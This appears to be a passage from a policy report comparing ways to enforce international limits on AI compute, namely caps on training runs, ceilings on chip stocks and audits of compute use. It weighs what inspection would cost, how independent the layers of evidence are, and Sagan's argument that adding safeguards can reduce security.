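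In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training then adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The attempts are ordinary use of the model, so the MIRI draft's counting rule would probably miss the computation they use, as it does with generated data.

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer, which often improves the result. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* is named after the mismatch between such methods and rules that centre on training. Aguirre's cap on running speed would only partly restrain this, since a company could still run many copies.

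Widening the run cap requires deciding which activities to count, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies as a key challenge. The paper proposes seven principles for an accounting standard and aims to avoid discouraging responsible risk management. Counting safety tests towards the cap would give a developer close to the limit a reason to test less, while exempting them would give it a reason to label other work as safety testing.

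Better monitoring cannot settle these questions of definition. The MIRI Summary describes a method by Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that detects training from a chip's memory and power use, and one by Naci Cankaya that lets inspectors reproduce a model's outputs exactly. Either method could show that a chip was running a finished model, but an inspector would still have to let the chip keep running it, because the cap allows it.

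A ceiling on the total chip stock, which the MIRI draft lacks, covers all of these uses because they all need chips. An actor with 3,200 H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP a year, whether it uses them for one training run, a million experiments or answering questions.

### Auditing how companies divide their computing

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose controlling this computation without reducing the number of chips. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing and agree to use less of it to make AI more capable. An illustration on their site shows such research falling from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, with 51% going to customers. These numbers are examples, not measurements of any company.

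Each company would keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in chip-hours. The entry for each job would record who ran it, on what type of chip, and when. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data. Entries for jobs that ran a finished model would include the model's name, the amount of text it processed and, if the company keeps one, a transcript.

AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Work would count as capabilities research if it made AI more capable at all, even if it also made AI safer. This would include experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and using existing models to help with any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that the line is hard to draw, but they think its exact position matters little as long as companies cannot greatly improve their models with computing that isn't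 counted as capabilities research.

Companies would publish a summary perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen want it to appear where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California law requires, and later in financial reports or under a dedicated regulation. They still list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership among the remaining risks.

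They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to get round it. They claim that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even when that pressure is significant. If that means 6% of all a company's computing, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really have used 26%, nearly a third more than it reported.

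An error of that size would be tolerable for checking the overall pace of research, but too large for checking single runs. Over two weeks, 50,000 H100s provide 16.8 million chip-hours, and six per cent of that is about a million, enough for three runs at the MIRI cap. The audit would therefore have to work alongside the run cap.

Random checks would help. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 5% of the computing in this category was really capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project 79% of the time. If the share was 1%, the chance would be 26% for a single sample and more than 99.9% over a year of samples taken every two weeks. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project on seeing it, but a disguise that works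 once will probably work again.

Dean and Larsen warn that two of the weaknesses that most worry them, mislabelled research and the use of computing from outside the company, can occur without deliberate deception. For example, a job run on rented chips may never enter the company's log. An auditor could detect a large shortfall in logged computing on the company's own chips by comparing the log's total with the chip registry, but would need the rental providers' customer records to find unlogged work on rented chips.

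A less complete check would take less work. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing and ask whether they are for capabilities research. This would catch a few large projects quickly but miss thousands of small experiments.

Some people would prefer to regulate each company's level of risk directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says this would be ideal if regulators did it well, since it would reward safer methods even when they used more computing. But the paper concludes that such a rule would hold up less well under a hostile or incompetent government, because judging risk is subjective. Dividing jobs into two categories also takes judgement, though an auditor can check the total number of chip-hours.

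### Laws that attach to developers

Existing laws with FLOP thresholds place duties on developers, not on chip owners. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in total, including fine-tuning and the generation of training data | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents |
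| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developers, with the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

A training run of 9×10^24 FLOP would be nine times the cap in MIRI's draft, yet it would fall below all three thresholds. Under the EU law, the Commission can also designate a smaller model as a serious risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not one.

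The EU's counting rule is broader than MIRI's because it includes the computation used to generate training data, which is part of what a cap on single runs misses. It doesn't include experiments on other models or heavy use of the model after release.

The revenue tests create another gap. A new company with rich investors but little revenue could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and avoid California's heaviest duties. Lawmakers chose these tests to spare small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company's models can do.

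All three laws rely on developers to count their own FLOP. A developer that underreported its total could escape the duties altogether, and regulators would have no chip registry to check the figure against. The thresholds don't require the data centre that hosted the run to report it. The laws cover a developer based outside their territory only if it does business inside it.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners of computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s to report the clusters' existence and location. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. With both reports, an official could have compared a developer's account of its training with the capacity of the cluster it used.

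Lawmakers could go further and make data-centre operators report large runs by their customers. An operator knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the FLOP used, whatever the developer claims. A developer that rented its chips would then need the operator's help to hide a run. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would file both reports itself.

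## Weighing extra inspection against the gain in security

Closing the gaps between the two limits takes more visits, more records and more people who see confidential work. An assessor has to weigh that burden against how much the extra inspection lowers the chance that a violation goes unnoticed. No agency inspects AI chips under a treaty yet, but the published budgets of nuclear and chemical inspectors give a sense of scale.

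### What nuclear and chemical inspection costs

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. That is about €57,000 per field verification, though the verification budget also covers the cameras, laboratories and analysts.

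In 2024, IAEA inspection visits averaged two or three per site across more than 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about 38 people worldwide on an average day.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). It used to inspect 241 industrial sites a year, according to India (2025). A draft plan for 2026 cut that to 210, and India objected that the budget could still pay for 241.

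| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million |
| Verification share | €171.4 million | €33.2 million |
| Visits a year | Nearly 3,000 (2025) | 210 industry inspections (draft plan for 2026) |
| Verification money per visit | About €57,000 | At most €158,000 |

The OPCW figure is an upper limit because the same money pays for other verification work.

Chip inspectors would probably have more sites to visit than the IAEA does. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and everyone else owns some 6.4 million H100-equivalents. If those sat in clusters of 1,000 on average (an invented figure), there would be 6,400 sites, about five times as many as the IAEA visits. Visiting each site twice a year at the IAEA's cost per visit would come to roughly €730 million. The world's chips would cost nearly $700 billion at the price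 MIRI gives for sixteen H100s, so a year of inspections would cost about a thousandth as much as the chips.

Governments nevertheless struggle to pay much smaller bills. The EU complained that members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of that year's dues. The Korea Times opinion article *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) says the United States and China account for 45% of the budget and both increasingly pay late. Under the MIRI draft, the same two governments would fund the agency that enforces both compute limits. If either stopped paying, the chip counters and the run inspectors would both lose their salaries, so late payment could cause both limits to fail together.

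### Shared costs and separate costs

The price of a second limit depends on which limit comes first, because some of the work serves both.

| Cost | Serves both | Mainly the stock ceiling | Mainly the run cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to enter sites | ✓ | | |
| Chip registry | ✓ | | |
| Search for undeclared chips | | ✓ | |
| Monitoring of chip factories and transfers | | ✓ | |
| Review of code and approval of runs | | | ✓ |
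| Devices that monitor what chips do | | | ✓ |
| Trusted computers for reruns | | | ✓ |

An inspector who is already in a building to check training runs can count the chips with little extra work. For a government with a working cap on training runs, most of the added work of limiting chip stocks would therefore be searching for hidden chips and monitoring factories. The run cap also depends on that search, because without the search, the cap would cover only people who volunteer.

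Adding a limit on training runs to an existing limit on chip stocks requires more inspection. Counting chips takes only occasional visits, with seals and cameras in between, but Scher and colleagues expect that verifying what the chips are doing would at first require inspectors to have ongoing physical access. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so if each site needed an American and a Chinese inspector at all times, a thousand sites would require 10,000 inspectors.

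Approvals could take even more work. Under the MIRI draft, each training run of 10^23 FLOP needs permission. If 1% of the world's AI chips did nothing but runs of that size, they would finish about 190 a day, or 69,000 a year, more than twenty times the number of visits the IAEA makes in a year.

The wait would also matter to developers. Ten thousand H100s finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in under three hours, so a two-day approval would take 17 times as long as the run. American export rules are slower still. The November rule on remote access allows 90 days for obtaining a licence, which may suit a rental contract that lasts for years but would stop most experiments. A compute agency could instead borrow from the exemption for American-headquartered buyers, which replaces licences with monthly reports. It could approve a series of runs that use the same code, then check a random sample.

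Enforcing the two limits also exposes different secrets. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a company has and how it connects its machines, while checking a training run can reveal code, data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who steals the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

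MIRI suggests that inspectors can reduce the exposure by studying sample workloads at a data centre once, learning which patterns of power use and network traffic go with innocent work, and afterwards watching only those patterns from outside. It concedes that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against someone trying to fool them. Getting stronger evidence usually requires a closer look at the work itself.

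### The six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues offer the most complete set of evidence for checking compliance with rules on AI computing. They claim that a full version of any one of their six layers could verify compliance by itself, and that combining layers would add redundancy.

Some AI chips have a security feature called secure boot, which lets them start only if their built-in software carries a valid signature. Some can also run work in a protected area and sign a report on what ran there. Chips with stronger versions of these features could log their work for confidential analysis. These logs would give the clearest view of how a chip is used, but owners might have to replace chips that are too insecure.

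Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A network tap that both sides have examined could copy this traffic, and analysts could check whether it fits the work the owner declared. Owners could add taps to existing machines, although the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip.

Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power use, and analysts use these readings to estimate how much computing took place. The analysts then rerun samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured. If the declared jobs are genuine but add up to much less computing than estimated, the owner has left some work undeclared.

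The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which includes human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

The scheme is meant for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. 1,000 H100s can finish a run at the MIRI cap in only 12 days, and a cluster of sixteen chips is far below this scale. The layers therefore suit a high cap such as Aguirre's better than they suit the MIRI draft.

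### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues claim that the six layers are "largely independent". One way to test this is to ask who could disable each layer.

| Layer | Depends on the chip maker? | Depends on the host state? | Depends on site access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Heavily | Partly, since it could tell owners to block reports | To check for tampering |
| Network taps | Partly | Yes | Yes |
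| Analog sensors | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | No | Yes, unless they have left the country | No |
| Interviews | No | Yes | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | No | No | No |

A hostile host state could obstruct five of the six layers. In July 2025, for example, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. If a state shut inspectors out completely, only national intelligence would still work, and intelligence from a rival state is the hardest source for third countries to check. When inspectors are investigating a company, the host state usually supports them, so several layers can provide separate evidence.

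The chip maker is a narrower but serious weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state with its own chip laboratories could not afford to tamper with thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, since it would appear in every chip of that production run. If the same company also supplied the registry's sales records, one compromised supplier could corrupt both the chip count and the monitoring.

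Analysts would need trusted clusters for both network taps and analog sensors, so an opponent who tampered with a cluster could make false declarations pass both tests. Using two clusters, each controlled by a different government, would remove this shared weakness but require more hardware.

### Which tools are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Sorting some of them by the limit they serve gives this picture:

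| Readiness | Stock ceiling | Run cap |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, analysis of trade data, rough power monitoring | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, software that recognises training at cooperative sites |
| Needs engineering | Chip registry, software location checks | Identity checks on cloud customers, recognition software that resists deception |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant location hardware | FLOP counters on the chip, proofs of training, sealed monitoring processors |
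| Speculative | On-chip limits on links between chips | Joint cryptographic approval of runs |

The tools for enforcing the cap on training runs are less mature. Until they improve, inspectors would have to rely largely on visits and records. MIRI thinks in-person inspection could begin almost immediately.

Software that recognises training has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Even without disguise, most of its alarms would be false if forbidden jobs were rare. If a site ran 10,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. Only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Inspectors could use it to choose which jobs to examine, but not to prove a violation.

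Location checks are cheap by comparison. The paper cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Counting FLOP on the chip would also need little silicon. One published design would take up less than 1% of an H100, although, according to the paper, proper protection against attack would probably need more space.

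Delay is the larger drawback. Strong on-chip mechanisms would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. Work that began in 2027 would therefore take effect between about 2032 and 2035. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, but engineers built these to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

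The mechanisms also don't need to be unbreakable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the standard nuclear inspectors apply to their seals, that tampering should leave evidence. For companies and criminals, breaking the protection should cost more than obeying the rule. If a state tampers with chips, inspectors should be able to find the damage by cutting open a sample. This standard saves engineering effort, but it works only if inspectors can reach the chips, so the on-chip layer still depends partly on site access.

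Better technology appeals to Scher and colleagues partly because it would reduce the number of inspections. But if the agency then stopped inspecting altogether, it would replace one source of evidence with another and gain no redundancy. To have both, it would need to keep some inspections after the devices arrive.

### Sagan's case against more guards

The calculations so far assume that an extra check can only help. After the attacks of September 2001 prompted calls for more guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could reduce security.

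Each added guard is another possible insider threat. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal (an invented figure), the chance that a force includes at least one disloyal guard is about 10% with ten guards and 39% with fifty. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. The added safeguard is then a shared cause of failure, because a disloyal guard can disable the other protections from inside.

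People also work less carefully when they expect somebody else to catch what they miss. In 2012 three protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. Officers heard them hammering on a building but assumed it was maintenance work.

Sagan's third concern was overconfidence, since an organisation that trusts its backups may take greater risks. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals. When engineers warned in January 1986 that cold weather might stop the first seal from working, the manufacturer's managers approved the launch partly because they expected the second to hold. The cold affected both seals, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

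Enforcing both limits could create three problems. More inspectors at data centres would mean more people who could steal weights or take bribes. Staff who maintain the registry might let a doubtful entry pass because other staff watch the training runs. A council that trusted both limits might raise the cap or allow larger unmonitored clusters than it would if it had only one limit.

Sagan's opponents include Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte, who studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. They found crews with many overlapping checks and good safety records, and they credited the overlap with part of the success. But carrier crews train together constantly and see the results of a mistake within seconds, while inspectors might not learn of a missed data centre for years.

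For compute limits, a better reply is that the risk from each new person depends on the power they receive. An extra guard with a key gives attackers another way in. An analyst abroad who can only raise an alarm does not, and bribing the analyst removes one warning but leaves the others in place. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run, so one corrupt inspector cannot let it through alone. If either approval were enough, each additional inspector would weaken the cap. Designers should therefore let extra checkers object but not approve. This does little to prevent theft, because even a person who can only object may need to see the secrets.

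An assessor can use the earlier invented inputs to test how much harm carelessness from mutual reliance, the second problem, could do. The probability of missing hidden chips is 0.10 with the chip inventory alone and 0.058 with the inventory and human sources together. For the pair to do worse than the inventory alone, carelessness would have to raise the rate of separate misses to about 23% for both sources, from about 5% for the inventory and 16% for the human sources. That would be a severe decline, so mutual reliance is more likely to reduce the gain than to reverse it. An agency can watch for carelessness by planting false entries and recording which team finds them.

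Overconfidence is harder to measure and correct because it affects the people who set the limits. One defence is to set the cap and the ceiling each as though the other did not exist. The council would then treat the second limit as a margin against error, not as a reason to relax the first.

### Comparing four designs

This comparison of four designs uses the same invented inputs. It also assumes a 0.05 probability that monitoring misses a forbidden run on declared chips, as in the earlier example of the two routes.

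| Design | Run on hidden chips goes unnoticed | Run on declared chips goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Run cap without a chip count | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Stock ceiling alone | 0.058 | No rule forbids it |
| Both limits, shared cause of 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.05 |
| Both limits, shared cause cut to 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.05 |

If training runs are capped but chips are not counted, only human sources can reveal hidden chips. A ceiling on the total chip stock, used alone, restores the count, but an owner of 50,000 declared H100s could still train any model it liked in full view of the inspectors, though the ceiling would slow it down.

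Having both limits lowers an opponent's chance of going unnoticed from 0.20 under the cap alone to 0.058, assuming the opponent chooses the easier of the two routes. Most of the expense in the earlier list goes toward this gain.

Cutting the probability of the shared cause from 0.05 to 0.01 more than halves the chance of missing hidden chips, and it may require few extra inspectors. The agency could collect sales records from server makers as well as from the chip designer, put the two inspection teams under different heads, and require governments to pay several years' dues in advance. An opponent who could use either hidden or declared chips would then turn to declared chips, where the chance of a miss is still 0.05, so better monitoring of those would be the next priority.

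More inspection of the same kind adds much less security. Suppose the agency keeps the shared cause at 0.05 and adds a third source that the shared cause also defeats and that misses one violation in five for separate reasons. The chance that every source misses a violation falls only from 0.058 to about 0.052. Even if the third source never failed for separate reasons, the chance would fall only to 0.05. If the agency instead adds a source that the shared cause cannot affect, such as a foreign satellite service, the chance falls to about 0.029, although that source misses half of all violations. That is nearly as low as when the agency cuts the shared cause to 0.01.

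Adding layers cannot push the chance of joint failure below the probability of a cause that defeats every layer. Money should therefore go first to separating the evidence each layer relies on, and then to extra inspection visits. An assessor can estimate the value of those visits from how much of the remaining risk has separate causes.

The rule also applies to how governments respond to warnings. If they ignored one warning in ten, the design with a shared cause of 0.05 would stop about 85% of violations on hidden chips. Cutting the shared cause to 0.01 would raise that to about 88%. If governments instead acted on nineteen warnings in twenty, the share would rise to 89% or 90% without adding inspectors. A fixed list of penalties that both governments accept beforehand might therefore strengthen the two limits more than hiring inspectors would.

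### When one limit is enough

A cap on training runs can be enough on its own when companies rent chips from large commercial clouds and the government wants the cap to work. Billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long, and hiding 10,000 chips from the police would be hard. An audit of how a company divides its computing could cover the experiments that a cap misses. In these conditions, a national search for every small cluster would cost a lot and catch few violators.

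A ceiling on chip stocks alone can be enough for a country with few chips and no chip factories. If its total stock stayed below 3,200 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least a year. Inspectors would have to count the chips and check for imports, but they would not need to examine code or training data. This would work only if the country could not rent chips abroad and the ceiling fell as algorithms improved.

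Where tools to verify chip use are missing, an agency could start with the chip ceiling, using the registry and physical inspections, and add the cap on training runs once it had the staff or devices to enforce it. Until then, the ceiling would have to limit the total stock or the links between clusters, because a limit on unmonitored chips alone works only if someone is monitoring the rest.

The second limit is also poor value when nearly all the failures come from one shared cause. If that cause had a probability of 0.10 in the example, adding human sources to the inventory would not improve security, and the agency should remove part of the cause before it pays for both.

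None of these exceptions applies to the United States or China. Both countries have large declared data centres, enough chips to hide a dangerous number, and control over the people who would have to report a violation.
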